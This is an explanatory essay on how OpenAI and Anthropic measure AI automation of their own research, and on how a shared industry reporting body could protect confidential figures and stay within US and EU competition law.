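Both companies published measures of their own research in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human workday by mid-August. OpenAI also announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

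Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measured how much of the company's AI research and development its model, Claude, led. That share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work and was not fully autonomous in any area measured.

Both companies also draw on Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), which is modelled on O*NET, a US catalogue of jobs and their tasks. Epoch AI divides AI research into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. It lists more than 60 tasks across these phases and rates how far AI automates each one, from 0 (no use) to 5 (autonomous). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises and approves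 the result. Anthropic based its index on the scale. OpenAI used the task list only to sort its agents' tokens by type of work. Its ratio of 3.1 doesn't depend on the list or the scale, so the shared source doesn't make the companies' headline figures comparable.

| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline figure | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Claude leads 26% of the work | A ratio with no upper limit against a share that stops at 100% |
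| Evidence | Records of agent use | Slack messages and other internal documents | One tracks running time, the other who did the work |
| Epoch AI's framework | Sorts agents' tokens by task | Rates the level of automation | A task can use many tokens under close direction |
| Successful task | May include human interventions | Needs no corrections | The same session can count differently |
| Number of agents | Busiest moment of the day for each researcher | About 30,000 at once on one platform | Different units and coverage |

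The running-time ratio depends on how fast the agents work. If new chips let OpenAI's agents do the same work in half the time, the ratio would fall from 3.1 to 1.55 even though researchers had delegated just as much. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* notes that the ratio also doesn't show how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher uses more than $600 of inference a day at its public prices, but a change in those prices would change this figure even if usage stayed the same.

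Anthropic's 26% depends on the boundary between levels 3 and 4, and Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. An engineer might ask L-5 to find out why a training run keeps crashing, then redirect it twice. Assessors could disagree about whether this is close direction or supervision. More than 90% of Anthropic's work is at level 3 or above and none is at level 5, so at least 64% is at level 3. If a different reading of the boundary moved a quarter of that work up to level 4, Claude's share would rise from 26% to about 42%. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype.

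The two companies' success rates aren't directly comparable because they define success differently. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, counting a session as a success only if it needed no corrections. OpenAI's figures include successes with human help, and over half of its successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. If OpenAI's agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks, they did so without intervention on fewer than 30%. Each company also used an AI system to judge success, and the two systems might disagree about the same session.

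Converting one company's data into the other's unit doesn't make the two much easier to compare. If 30,000 agents ran around the clock, they would work 720,000 hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour workdays. With a hypothetical staff of 5,000, that is 18 agent-workdays per person, nearly six times OpenAI's ratio. The difference could come from heavier use, from counting agents that are waiting for instructions, or from a wrong guess about staff numbers.

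### A minimum common return

Both companies have expressed interest in a shared approach. Anthropic urged other developers to publish similar measurements, according to Yeni Şafak's *Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic AI research*. OpenAI wants a requirement for companies to track their progress towards recursive self-improvement publicly. A first common return could be fairly short:

| Item | What to define | Who should produce it |
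|---|---|---|
| General capability | Private tasks, common harness, token limit, success per attempt | The same independent evaluator for every developer |
| Best result on the same tests | The developer's own harness and every setting | The developer, with the evaluator repeating a sample |
| Dangerous capabilities | Pass marks set in advance, safeguards on and off | A government institute |
| Misbehaviour | Rates in tests, signs of recognition, incidents in real work | The evaluator for tests, the developer for incidents |
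| Agent-hours and human hours | Active time only, with the same job categories | The developer, from its logs |
| Internal inference and safety research | Chip-hours, covering every model | The developer, from its workload records |
| Level of automation | Epoch AI's tasks and scale, weighted by the human time each task would take | An outside panel rating samples from every company |

Government institutes are well suited to testing for dangerous capabilities because they can handle results that would help an attacker, and some already have the expertise. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, compares how well models and PhD-level experts write laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. An independent evaluator is better placed than a developer to run the general tests, since a developer has an incentive to choose favourable settings. Only the developer has the logs, but it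 could hire an outside organisation to run its staff surveys, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

The panel should have different assessors rate some tasks a second time and publish how often the assessors disagree. If disagreements could move a company's result by 15 points, a five-point rise between quarters would mean very little.

The compute entries have to cover every model because companies can move work between them. In August, OpenAI restricted Astra to higher-security research systems. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the loss. Those figures imply that total allocation fell by only about 2%, whereas a report limited to the newest model would have shown a large slowdown.

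For agent use, developers should send the days of agent work and the days of human work separately, and let the body calculate the ratio. If Larkfield reports 9,000 days of agent work and 3,000 days of human work, and Fenwick reports 500 of each, the combined ratio is 2.7. Averaging the companies' own ratios of 3 and 1 would give 2, because it treats the two research departments as the same size.

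## Protecting each company's confidential figures

The returns described so far would put every member's chip stock, training compute, internal use and test results in one place. Most frontier developers keep at least some of these figures secret. Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report* reproduces Google's answers to a questionnaire about its Gemini 2.5 model. Google endorsed the Frontier Model Forum's method for counting compute but didn't disclose how much it used for the final training run, or the total including experiments. It argued that a FLOP figure, combined with the number of parameters and details of the architecture and data, could give competitors an idea of its approach and help attackers work out more. It also withheld the model's cost, which could expose its research investments and product plans.

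A rival can use the formula for training compute to work out a figure that a company withheld from those it disclosed. If Fenwick disclosed 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for F-2's main run and 10¹¹ active parameters, a rival could divide the compute by six times the parameters and get 2 × 10¹³ training tokens, a figure Fenwick never released. Compute alone reveals less, although a rival might guess a public model's size from its price and speed and then use the same formula. Google's argument is therefore strong against publishing a full return, but much weaker against sending one total to a confidential recipient.

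*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that two of 13 developers, IBM and Writer, disclosed the compute for their final training run. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP a year earlier but then stopped. The models thought to use the most compute came from the most secretive developers, perhaps because companies that invest heavily in compute see it as a competitive advantage. IBM's openness is weak evidence of how much disclosure would harm a frontier developer, since IBM put the total cost of its model at about $10 million.

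### Who could use each figure

| Company-level figure | A rival could learn | An investor could learn | An attacker could learn | Widest sensible audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of a released model | Its rough cost and perhaps the amount of data | What it costs to keep up | Little | The public, after a delay |
| Parameters and training tokens | Design choices | Little | Details that help in copying the model | The company's auditor |
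| Chip stock and planned deliveries | When the company could train a larger model | Spending commitments and demand for chips | Which sites matter, if the return names them | The body's staff and governments |
| Division of compute by use | Research strategy, or the start of a new training run | Whether customer demand is growing | Little | The body's staff and governments |
| Tokens and users | Commercial success | Sales trends before the accounts appear | Little | The public, if the company agrees |
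| Test results for an unreleased model | The size of its lead and a likely release date | A coming product | Which model is worth stealing | The developer and a government office |
| Security measures | Little | Exposure to a costly breach | Weak points | Governments |

The last column never lists the other members, because they should get only what the public gets, at the same time. Members can already subtract their own figures from any total, so they learn more from it than outsiders do. A private ranking would be worse, because a company that was behind would find out, and knowing this can make a close race more dangerous.

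The body's staff need individual companies' returns only if they have to check or correct them. A member might reasonably ask the body to name the staff who have access, log each time they use it, and require them to wait before joining a rival. Governments can receive more, but different offices need different data, and one that tests models for dangerous abilities has no obvious need for Larkfield's chip orders.

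At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risks before and during training. They also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would share more detailed information with trusted actors such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (Belfield, January 2025) examines what that promise would require for a large training run, considering item by item whether to share information with the public or with governments.

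Belfield's list starts with the training run's expected start and end dates, the expected compute, a description of the data and the capability level the company expects the model to reach. It also covers the computing clusters, the security measures, the teams that will test the model, and how the company will monitor capabilities and risks during training. Early notice would let government evaluators reserve staff and let cyber agencies help protect the run. He doubts that reporting would be much of a burden, because companies must already know all this to plan the work.

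He expects companies to object most to publishing the dates, compute, data and expected capability. Rivals could release earlier to beat an announced date, or use the compute figure to estimate costs. He gives arguments for and against publishing these items but doesn't decide between them. He is firmer that the public should learn only that security measures are sufficient, while governments can have the details. A cluster's location could help an attacker, but he expects satellite images and power connections to reveal the largest sites anyway. He sees little reason to keep the names of outside testers secret, since companies usually publish them after training.

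Belfield notes that training time, compute, data and expected capability should be consistent with each other, so a government can compare them and question a company whose figures aren't. A rival could use the same comparison to estimate a figure the company hasn't published. This is a good reason to give the whole set to a government and publish at most one or two items from it.

### Delays, ranges and indices

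Delaying publication is the simplest protection. Six months after Larkfield begins training L-5, the start date is much less useful to a rival that wants to release something first. Delay works less well for quantities that grow steadily. If a report shows that Larkfield had 600,000 H100-equivalents six months ago, and readers know that its stock doubles each year, they can estimate today's stock at about 850,000.

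The body could conceal exact amounts by publishing ranges, such as 500,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents for Larkfield. But when a company moves from one range to the next, readers can tell its figure for that quarter almost exactly, because it has just passed the boundary. Wider ranges make this happen less often but also make the report less informative.

An index sets the first period at 100 and shows later figures relative to it. This hides the actual figures unless someone learns the figure for any one period, which is enough to calculate the rest. Even without that figure, an index for a small group of companies can reveal a rival's growth.

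Suppose the body has only three members. At the start of the year, Larkfield reports 50 units of capacity, Fenwick 35 and a small developer called Ashby 5, where a unit is 12,000 H100-equivalents. The body publishes only an index, which rises from 100 to 130 over the year, while Fenwick grows from 35 units to 40. Fenwick doesn't know the starting total but guesses that it was between 80 and 100 units. If it was 80, the other two companies grew from 45 units to 64, or 42%. If it was 100, they grew from 65 to 90, or 38%. Fenwick can therefore infer that its rivals' combined capacity grew by about 40%, even without knowing how large they are.

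### Totals and the p% rule

If the body publishes the starting total of 90, Fenwick can subtract its own 35 and see that Larkfield and Ashby have 55 between them. Larkfield can't have more than 55, and it has 50, so Fenwick can estimate Larkfield's capacity to within 10%.

Statistical offices face this problem when a few large firms dominate an industry. One of their standard tests is the p% rule. It suppresses a total if the second-largest contributor could use it to estimate the largest contributor's figure to within p%. The office subtracts the two largest contributions from the total and suppresses the total if

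remainder < (p/100) × largest contribution

With p set at 15, the threshold is 15% of Larkfield's 50 units, or 7.5. The remainder is Ashby's 5 units, which is below the threshold, so the body has to suppress the total. Only the remainder keeps Fenwick from knowing Larkfield's figure exactly.

Withholding one number may not be enough. If the body withholds the total of 90 but publishes 60 units for research and 30 for serving customers, anyone can add them. It also has to withhold at least one of those figures and check that readers can't work out the missing numbers from any other table.

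The p% rule also assumes that Fenwick knows nothing about Ashby except that its capacity isn't negative. AI developers know much more about each other, because analysts publish estimates of each company's chips. If an outside estimate puts Ashby between 4 and 7 units, Larkfield must have between 48 and 51, and Fenwick's largest possible error in estimating Larkfield's capacity falls from 10% to 4%.

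A stricter version of the test takes such estimates into account. If companies can already estimate each other's figures to within q%, the remainder must be at least p/q times the largest contribution. With p at 15 and q at 50, Ashby would need 15 units before the body could publish the total. The body has to suppress more figures as outside estimates improve.

Changes in membership can also expose a company's figures. Suppose five members report a total of 300 units in the first quarter, a sixth then joins, and the total for the second quarter is 345. If readers expect the original five to have grown by 3% to 7%, they can estimate that those five have 309 to 321 units and the newcomer has 24 to 36. If the body also reports that the original five now have 315 units, to show like-for-like growth, readers can work out that the newcomer has exactly 30. They can work out a departing member's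 figure in the same way.

The body can avoid this by publishing only growth for a fixed group of companies, and no total, in any quarter when membership changes. It can add the newcomer to the calculation in the next quarter, when it has two figures for that company. Readers still get a continuous growth series, but the body should wait until several companies have joined or left before it publishes a new total.

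### How Boston added up wages without seeing them

These protections apply only to what the body publishes, so its own staff, or a thief, could still read the figures companies submit. The Boston Women's Workforce Council had to solve that problem for a survey of pay gaps among employers in Greater Boston.

Employers supported the survey, but it stalled over who would hold the data. *PETs in Practice* (Himmelsbach, Inverarity and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies feared legal and commercial trouble if they shared payroll figures. The organisations asked to hold the data feared lawsuits too. Boston University solved this problem with secure multi-party computation, a family of methods that lets several parties calculate a result from their combined data without revealing it to one another.

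The protocol that the university built needs only addition and a standard form of encryption. Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Multi-Party Computation for Analytics Deployed as a Lightweight Web Application*, describe four steps:

1. The council creates a pair of encryption keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the council has the private key that unlocks it.
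2. Each employer's web browser generates a random number, called a mask, and adds it to the employer's figure. The browser sends the masked figure to the university's server, along with the mask itself, locked with the council's public key.
3. The server adds up the masked figures.
4. The council collects that sum and the locked masks, unlocks the masks, adds them up and subtracts their total from the masked sum.

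The three developers could use the same method. In this small version, the arithmetic wraps around at 1,000, as a clock does at 12, so no one can learn anything about the original figure from the masked one alone.

| | True figure | Random mask | Masked figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield | 50 | 730 | 780 |
| Fenwick | 35 | 412 | 447 |
| Ashby | 5 | 981 | 986 |
| Total after wrapping | 90 | 123 | 213 |

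The server can read only the last column, not the masks. The council sees the masks and the masked total of 213. It subtracts the sum of the masks, 123, to get the true total of 90 without seeing any company's figure. If the university and the council combined what they held, they could recover every submission. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that both organisations rely on their reputations and would face legal liability if they did this. A group of AI developers would want to give the two roles to organisations with different funders and no shared staff.

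The system worked at a useful scale, covering 166,705 employees at 114 companies in 2017, about 16% of the area's workforce (Lapets, Jansen and colleagues, *Accessible Privacy-Preserving Web-Based Data Analysis for Assessing and Addressing Economic Inequalities*). A council representative quoted in Boston University's *The Boston Women’s Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline* (2023) credited the platform's protection against hacking for employers' willingness to take part. Another reason was that the university spent much of the two years before the launch explaining the method to employers. A second project, on spending with minority-owned businesses, used a modified version with nine companies, closer to the number of frontier developers.

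Secure computation still doesn't protect a company's figure if the total itself reveals too much, because Fenwick can subtract its 35 from 90 however the body calculated the total. The Boston system required at least five contributors before it released a result, which would have blocked this total. But a minimum number of contributors isn't always enough. If five companies reported 50, 35, 3, 1 and 1, the total would again be 90 and the remainder 5, so the p% rule would suppress a figure that Boston's rule allowed.

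Applying the p% rule requires comparing individual contributions, which nobody in the Boston system can see. The university team has since built a more general tool, JIFF, that can run other calculations on hidden data. A reporting body could use a similar tool to test each total against the rule without seeing the contributions, and release only the totals that pass.

The other drawback is that nobody can inspect the individual figures behind a strange result. One company's mistake affects the whole total. Companies can resubmit while the session is open, but afterwards the mistake is often impossible to correct. In the nine-company project, one participant entered a number above the software's limit of about 4.3 billion. The team recovered from that error, but a developer that reported FLOP in the wrong unit could ruin an industry total without anyone noticing. A body that used only secure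 computation also couldn't recalculate old returns under new counting rules or warn a government about one company's model. The method is best suited to figures that nobody needs to see individually, such as chip-hours of internal inference.

### Why noise works better for large groups

Statistical agencies sometimes add a random amount to a result before they publish it. Differential privacy is a formal way to decide how much to add. A setting called ε (epsilon) limits how much any published result can depend on one contributor. At ε = 1, changing one company's figure can make a given result at most about 2.7 times more or less likely, so readers can't infer much about that company from the result.

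A common form of differential privacy adds random noise to the total. The average size of the noise is the most that one company's figure could change the total, divided by the privacy parameter ε. If each company could report anything from 0 to 50 units, the average error at ε = 1 is 50 units. That is tolerable if 100 companies report a total of 3,000 units, since the error is under 2%, but an error of more than half the total makes the result useless if three companies report 90 units.

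In *Combining Differential Privacy and Secure Multiparty Computation*, Pettai and Laud built a prototype that uses both methods and found the extra computation small enough to be practical. The obstacle is accuracy, because a small group needs as much noise as a large one but has a much smaller total. Repeated reports also weaken the protection. If capacity barely changes and the body adds fresh noise each quarter, averaging four reports removes about half of the noise.

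### Theft, subpoenas and share sales

A reporting body that stored every return would be an attractive target for spies and thieves, since one break-in could expose every member's figures. The body can limit the damage by leaving parameter counts and site details with the companies, encrypting each member's return with a separate key, and deleting returns on a fixed schedule. However, if it deletes old returns and later changes its counting rules, it can't recalculate the earlier figures to keep the series consistent.

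If someone copies the server in the Boston design, the inputs stay protected only while the council's private key is safe. The server holds both the masked figures and the encrypted masks, so a thief who later obtained the key could recover every input. The 2016 version used 1,024-bit keys, shorter than the 2,048-bit minimum in US government standards. A body holding sensitive data would need longer keys, with the private key stored away from the server, and should delete the encrypted masks once it has a result.

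In the US, a party to a lawsuit could obtain the same data lawfully by subpoena, which can demand relevant documents from an organisation that isn't involved in the case. A confidentiality agreement does not normally override that demand, although a judge can restrict who sees the documents. Federal statistical agencies have legal protection for data they collect under a promise of confidentiality, but a private reporting body would not get it automatically. Its safest course is to hold only the data it needs. It would have to set its deletion schedule in advance, because destroying records once a lawsuit is likely can be illegal.

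US securities law restricts listed companies from selectively giving important unpublished information to people who are likely to trade on it. It exempts disclosures to recipients who agree to keep the information confidential, so a properly drafted agreement should let a listed company report to the body. The body's staff would have to avoid trading shares in member companies, and probably in chipmakers too. Members would face the same restriction if they saw pooled figures on chip orders before everyone else, so the body should publish at an announced time, as governments do with economic statistics.

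Companies that sell shares must also tell investors things that rivals would like to know, as Anthropic did when it disclosed its compute spending in its prospectus. Those disclosures can undo the body's protections. If Larkfield's prospectus put its capacity at 50 units, Fenwick could use the total of 90 to calculate Ashby's 5 exactly. The body therefore has to repeat its suppression tests, including those for periods it has not yet published, when a member files new figures.

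### What three, five and ten members could publish

With three members, the body shouldn't publish regular totals. Even if all three were the same size and passed the p% rule, any two could combine their figures and work out the third's. A broad range for yearly growth is safer. In the index example, Fenwick could tell that its rivals had grown by about 40%. If the body had reported only that total capacity grew by between 25% and 50%, Fenwick could have narrowed its rivals' growth only to between 32% and 73%, even if it had guessed the starting total correctly.

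Five members of similar size can publish much more. For example, Epoch AI's median estimates for five developers at the end of 2025 add up to 6.13 million H100-equivalents. Subtracting the two largest, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, leaves 2.81 million, while the p% rule requires a remainder of only 0.26 million. If DeepMind learned the exact total, it could narrow its estimate of OpenAI's stock only slightly. The total would reduce the width of Epoch AI's 90% range for OpenAI from 0.94 million to about 0.77 million, assuming that the errors in the estimates are independent and roughly bell-shaped.

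Totals for new training runs are harder to protect. If only Larkfield finishes a model in a quarter, the industry total for that quarter is Larkfield's own figure. The body would have to combine quarters until enough companies had contributed.

| Members, if none dominates | Safe to publish | What readers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Definitions, and a broad range for yearly growth in capacity | Levels, shares by use and any sign of a change within the year |
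| Five | Rounded capacity and the share used for internal research, every six months; training compute once a year | Prompt training figures and most detailed breakdowns |
| Ten | Quarterly capacity, divided among the main uses where each figure passes the tests | Small categories and any one company's jump |

Having ten members instead of three makes the total safer only if enough of them are large. If Larkfield has 50 units, Fenwick has 35 and eight others share 5, the total is no safer. A body might reach ten by admitting developers like AI21 Labs, but such members would add almost nothing to the remainder that protects the largest company. AI21 Labs reported 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024, less than a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American laws.

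A five-member body could therefore provide most of the data needed for a shared picture of the industry, and its yearly figures could be enough for long-range forecasters. Early warning would still depend on individual members' reports, no matter how many members joined.

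## Staying within competition law

A published total can create legal trouble for members even if it hides each member's figures. Suppose Larkfield, a member, charges $10 per million tokens and is considering charging $12. If its rivals have idle chips, the increase will lose it 40% of its sales, and it will collect $7.20 for every $10 it collected before. If their chips are all busy, it will lose only 5% of its sales and collect $11.40. Larkfield's costs are mostly fixed, so it chooses the price that it expects will bring in the most revenue. If it thinks the two cases are equally likely, it expects to collect $9.30 and keeps its price at $10. Then an industry report shows that almost no chips are idle, so Larkfield raises its price, and customers pay more even though nobody has agreed on a price.

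In the US, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. An agreement to exchange figures may itself restrain trade, so a plaintiff doesn't have to prove an agreement on prices. The exchange can also be evidence of a secret deal. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. A few kinds, including price fixing and agreed limits on output, are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without weighing their effects. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that most safety cooperation among AI developers would probably survive the rule of reason, but that uncertainty may be enough to deter companies from cooperating.

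### Four American cases

In *Maple Flooring* (1925), the Supreme Court cleared a trade association whose members reported their costs, sales, prices and inventories to its secretary. The price figures covered completed sales, and the summaries did not identify which company made each sale. The statistics also appeared in trade journals that buyers read. The Court found no agreement on prices or output.

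The Court reached the opposite result in *Container Corporation* (1969). Eighteen companies made about 90% of the cardboard boxes shipped from plants in the southeastern US. When one asked another what it had last charged or quoted a particular customer, the other usually answered and expected the same in return. The companies had not agreed to charge the same price, but the Court still found a violation because the exchanges had steadied prices in a market with a few dominant sellers and interchangeable products.

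In *Gypsum* (1978), makers of plasterboard had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering to specific customers. The Court held that a criminal conviction required proof of intent as well as an effect on prices. It also said that exchanging prices and other information isn't automatically illegal and can make a market more efficient. Whether an exchange is legal depends on the structure of the industry and the kind of information, and current prices are the riskiest kind to share.

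*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) involved something closer to a reporting body. An employee accused 14 oil and petrochemical companies of holding down salaries using a shared survey that a consultant compiled. A lower court dismissed the case, but a federal appeals court revived it, without deciding whether the companies had broken the law. The consultant's role was not enough to get the case dismissed. The judges saw warning signs in the allegations that the survey covered current and future pay, that the companies met to discuss the results, and that employees could not see them.

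AI models are less interchangeable than cardboard boxes, and developers constantly release new ones, which makes it harder for a few sellers to coordinate prices. *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" in August. He wouldn't say whether four or five major labs were enough. The small number of companies is the reporting body's main weakness under these cases, because data are more useful for coordination with fewer rivals to watch.

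### A compute survey in the old safety zone

For about thirty years, companies that ran surveys could rely on a "safety zone", a set of conditions under which the FTC and the Justice Department would normally leave them alone. The agencies wrote it for surveys of prices and pay in health care, but lawyers in other industries used it too. Here is how it would apply to a survey of total computing capacity among the five developers in Epoch AI's estimates:

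| Condition | The compute survey | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | The reporting body collects the returns | Pass |
| The data are more than three months old | Figures for January to March appear in July | Pass, but early warnings would fail |
| At least five companies contribute to each statistic | All five report | Pass, until one misses a quarter |
| No company accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | OpenAI has 28% of the total and Google DeepMind 26% | Fail |
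| Readers can't identify any company's figure | The body tests each total before release | Pass, if outside estimates stay rough |

The same total easily passed the p% rule. The 25% limit is harder to meet because five companies have an average share of 20%, so any company more than a quarter larger than the average exceeds it. Bringing OpenAI down to 25% would require a total of 6.96 million H100-equivalents, so the body would need a sixth member with at least 830,000.

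The body could get around this by publishing an average of the five companies' percentages. For example, if it averaged the share of compute that each company uses for internal research, every company would count for 20% of the statistic. But that would give SpaceXAI as much weight as OpenAI, which has almost three times its capacity.

The agencies withdrew the safety zone in 2023. An official quoted in Arnold & Porter's *Crying Fowl* (2026) said it no longer matched how markets worked. A survey that meets the old conditions still looks better than one that doesn't, but a company can no longer rely on those conditions to predict what the agencies will do.

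### Agri Stats as a substitute for guidance

No new safety zone replaced the old one. In December 2024 the agencies also withdrew their broader guidelines on collaboration among competitors, which dated from 2000. Those guidelines had their own safety zones, one for collaborations whose members held no more than 20% of a market and one for joint research that faced at least three independent rivals. Felstead doubts that either zone would have helped frontier developers, and a body that included most of them would clearly struggle to qualify.

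The agencies began work on a replacement in February 2026 and took public comments on topics including data sharing until April 24, according to Winston & Strawn's *FTC And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026). They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) asked antitrust experts what the new version should cover. In the meantime, the agencies judge each case on general principles, as Keller and Heckman's *FTC and DOJ Launch Inquiry into Updating Antitrust Guidance for Business Collaborations* (2026) explains.

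The Justice Department's case against Agri Stats, an Indiana company, gives the most detailed indication of what information sharing the department now accepts. Agri Stats collected prices, output and costs directly from the accounting systems of chicken, pork and turkey processors. It standardized the figures and sold detailed reports back to the processors, but not to the restaurants and grocers that bought their meat. The government sued in September 2023, claiming that the reports helped processors raise prices and coordinate output. The acting head of the Antitrust Division said it was "a significant red flag" when companies shared data with close competitors but considered the same data too sensitive for the wider market.

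The two sides proposed a settlement on May 7, 2026, days before the trial. Mondaq's *DOJ Proposes Antitrust Settlement With Data Consultant* sets out the terms. Agri Stats would stop reporting production, cost and labour data for individual companies or plants, and could report sales data only in aggregated or statistical form. It could not rank contributors, name them or reveal how many had contributed to a figure. Data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, or 90 days if they reflected production decisions. Any interested American buyer could purchase the reports on reasonable terms. A court-appointed monitor would oversee the company for seven years, and it would pay $350,000 to the six states that had joined the case. Agri Stats did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement still needed a judge's approval after 60 days of public comment.

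Critics thought the government had given away too much in the deal. One antitrust lawyer quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stinks of Rotting Meat'* said it legalised price fixing as long as the big retailers and distributors could join in. The deal also let an Agri Stats subsidiary keep issuing its price reports much as before.

A reporting body could meet most of these terms. Publishing its totals for free would help customers more than selling them, and six-monthly totals would easily be old enough if the body waited 90 days after each period to publish. The ban on revealing how many companies contributed to a total would be harder to meet, because readers need to know which companies it covers. But the terms bind only Agri Stats, and a court could require more or less caution from another survey.

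Private plaintiffs can also sue, regardless of the agencies' views, and can normally recover three times their losses. *Agri Stats Settlement Targets Poultry Market Reforms* (Martin, 2026) reports that consumers were seeking approval for their own settlement with Agri Stats in August, after ten years of litigation.

### European rules and a ranking of the data

European Union law reaches similar results from a stricter starting point. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat some exchanges of information as restrictions "by object", which means the Commission doesn't have to prove that they affected the market. Examples include exchanges of pricing intentions, current and future production capacity, and future product features that matter to customers. One company telling another its plans can be enough, because the law presumes that the recipient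 will use what it learned if it stays in the market. An exchange through a third party also counts, and the third party may be liable too.

The guidelines treat aggregated figures more leniently when nobody can trace them to individual companies. They also treat old data as less sensitive, but set no fixed age because data goes out of date faster in some markets than in others. For sensitive figures, they suggest that companies use a trustee or a "clean team", a small group kept away from commercial decisions. Frontier developers sell in Europe, so a reporting body based in the US would have to comply with both US and European competition law.

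The data proposed for a common return carry very different risks under these rules. The ratings below are judgements based on the cases and guidelines, and they assume that rivals would receive each company's own figures.

| Data | Risk | Why | Safer form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of models released over a year ago | Low | The decisions are over and the products are on sale | Company figures, published to everyone |
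| Test results for released models | Low | Customers can test the models themselves | Company results, published to everyone |
| Present chip capacity and idle chips | High | Rivals can tell who is able to take more customers | An industry total, at least three months old |
| Tokens served to customers | High | The volume is close to a sales figure | An industry total, published with a longer delay |
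| Test results for unreleased models | Very high | They reveal a future product's features | The developer and a government office only |
| Future training dates and chip deliveries | Very high | They show when a rival will expand or release a model | The same, or no collection at all |

Aggregating the data in the last two rows doesn't make it safe to share. If the body announced that its members planned to start no large training runs before June, each member could compete less hard until then, even though the announcement named no one. Forecasters would lose some information if the body left planned deliveries out of its public reports, but they could still see the trend in past capacity.

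The body can receive more than it publishes, because a figure that never reaches a rival can't influence the rival's decisions. A company that reports only to a government isn't exchanging information with competitors. Larkfield can also publish its own capacity if it decides to do so alone, as a company might in a share prospectus. But if Larkfield and Fenwick agree that both will publish, a court could examine that agreement, even though each company releases only its own numbers.

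### Reporting is separate from slowing down

A member that reads a pooled report and decides on its own to train more slowly has probably not broken the law. Section 1 requires an agreement, and courts have refused to treat similar behaviour by rivals as proof of one. But if Larkfield and Fenwick promise each other to keep training runs below 10²⁷ FLOP, they have agreed to limit what they develop and sell.

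Felstead analyzes four versions of a pause from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which developers stop work after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. A company that pauses voluntarily, without any promise from others, runs little antitrust risk. Companies that sign a contract to pause together run a considerable risk, because a court might treat the contract as an output restriction that is illegal per se. Obeying a law that requires the pause doesn't violate antitrust law.

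The remaining version uses a mutual auditor. Each developer signs its own agreement with the same auditor and promises to pause if the auditor reports that any developer's model has failed. The developers make no direct promises to each other, but one company's failure still stops another's work. Felstead thinks the auditor's independence and objective tests might persuade a court to apply the rule of reason.

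A reporting body could become this kind of auditor with little change to its paperwork. If its rules said members would stop training whenever internal research passed 30% of compute, the quarterly total would become a signal to cut output. The body should therefore publish its figures without recommending a pace, and members should promise only to report. If members later want a joint limit, they should put it in a separate agreement with its own legal basis, so that a court could strike down the limit without ending the data series.

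An intermediary would face the greatest legal risk if it collected confidential figures in order to propose a cap, because the purpose of the figures would be to help competitors agree on output. That work should wait until a law authorises it, or at least until the competition agencies give a clear answer.

### The argument over a waiver

In his September essay on pacing, Amodei wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, disagreed, saying that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already been working together on safety for several weeks and that he saw no need for a waiver for those talks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

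The two positions are compatible if they concern different activities. Companies can discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities without agreeing to release fewer models. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercially available models. Nothing in that plan restricts output, but a coordinated slowdown would. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover such a slowdown, according to Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026).

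Ferguson objected on September 15, saying he was giving his personal opinion. He said that companies seeking both new regulations and an antitrust exemption were asking for barriers to protect themselves from challengers, and that "everyone should be deeply suspicious". Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing them under the protection of a waiver. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse and argued that companies could hold safety talks without an exemption.

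Cohere has its own commercial reasons to oppose the leaders, but its complaint would also apply to a reporting body run by a closed group of five. Open membership rules and simultaneous publication would answer much of that complaint, but they would not make an agreed slowdown lawful.

A senior American enforcer said in September that the agencies needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

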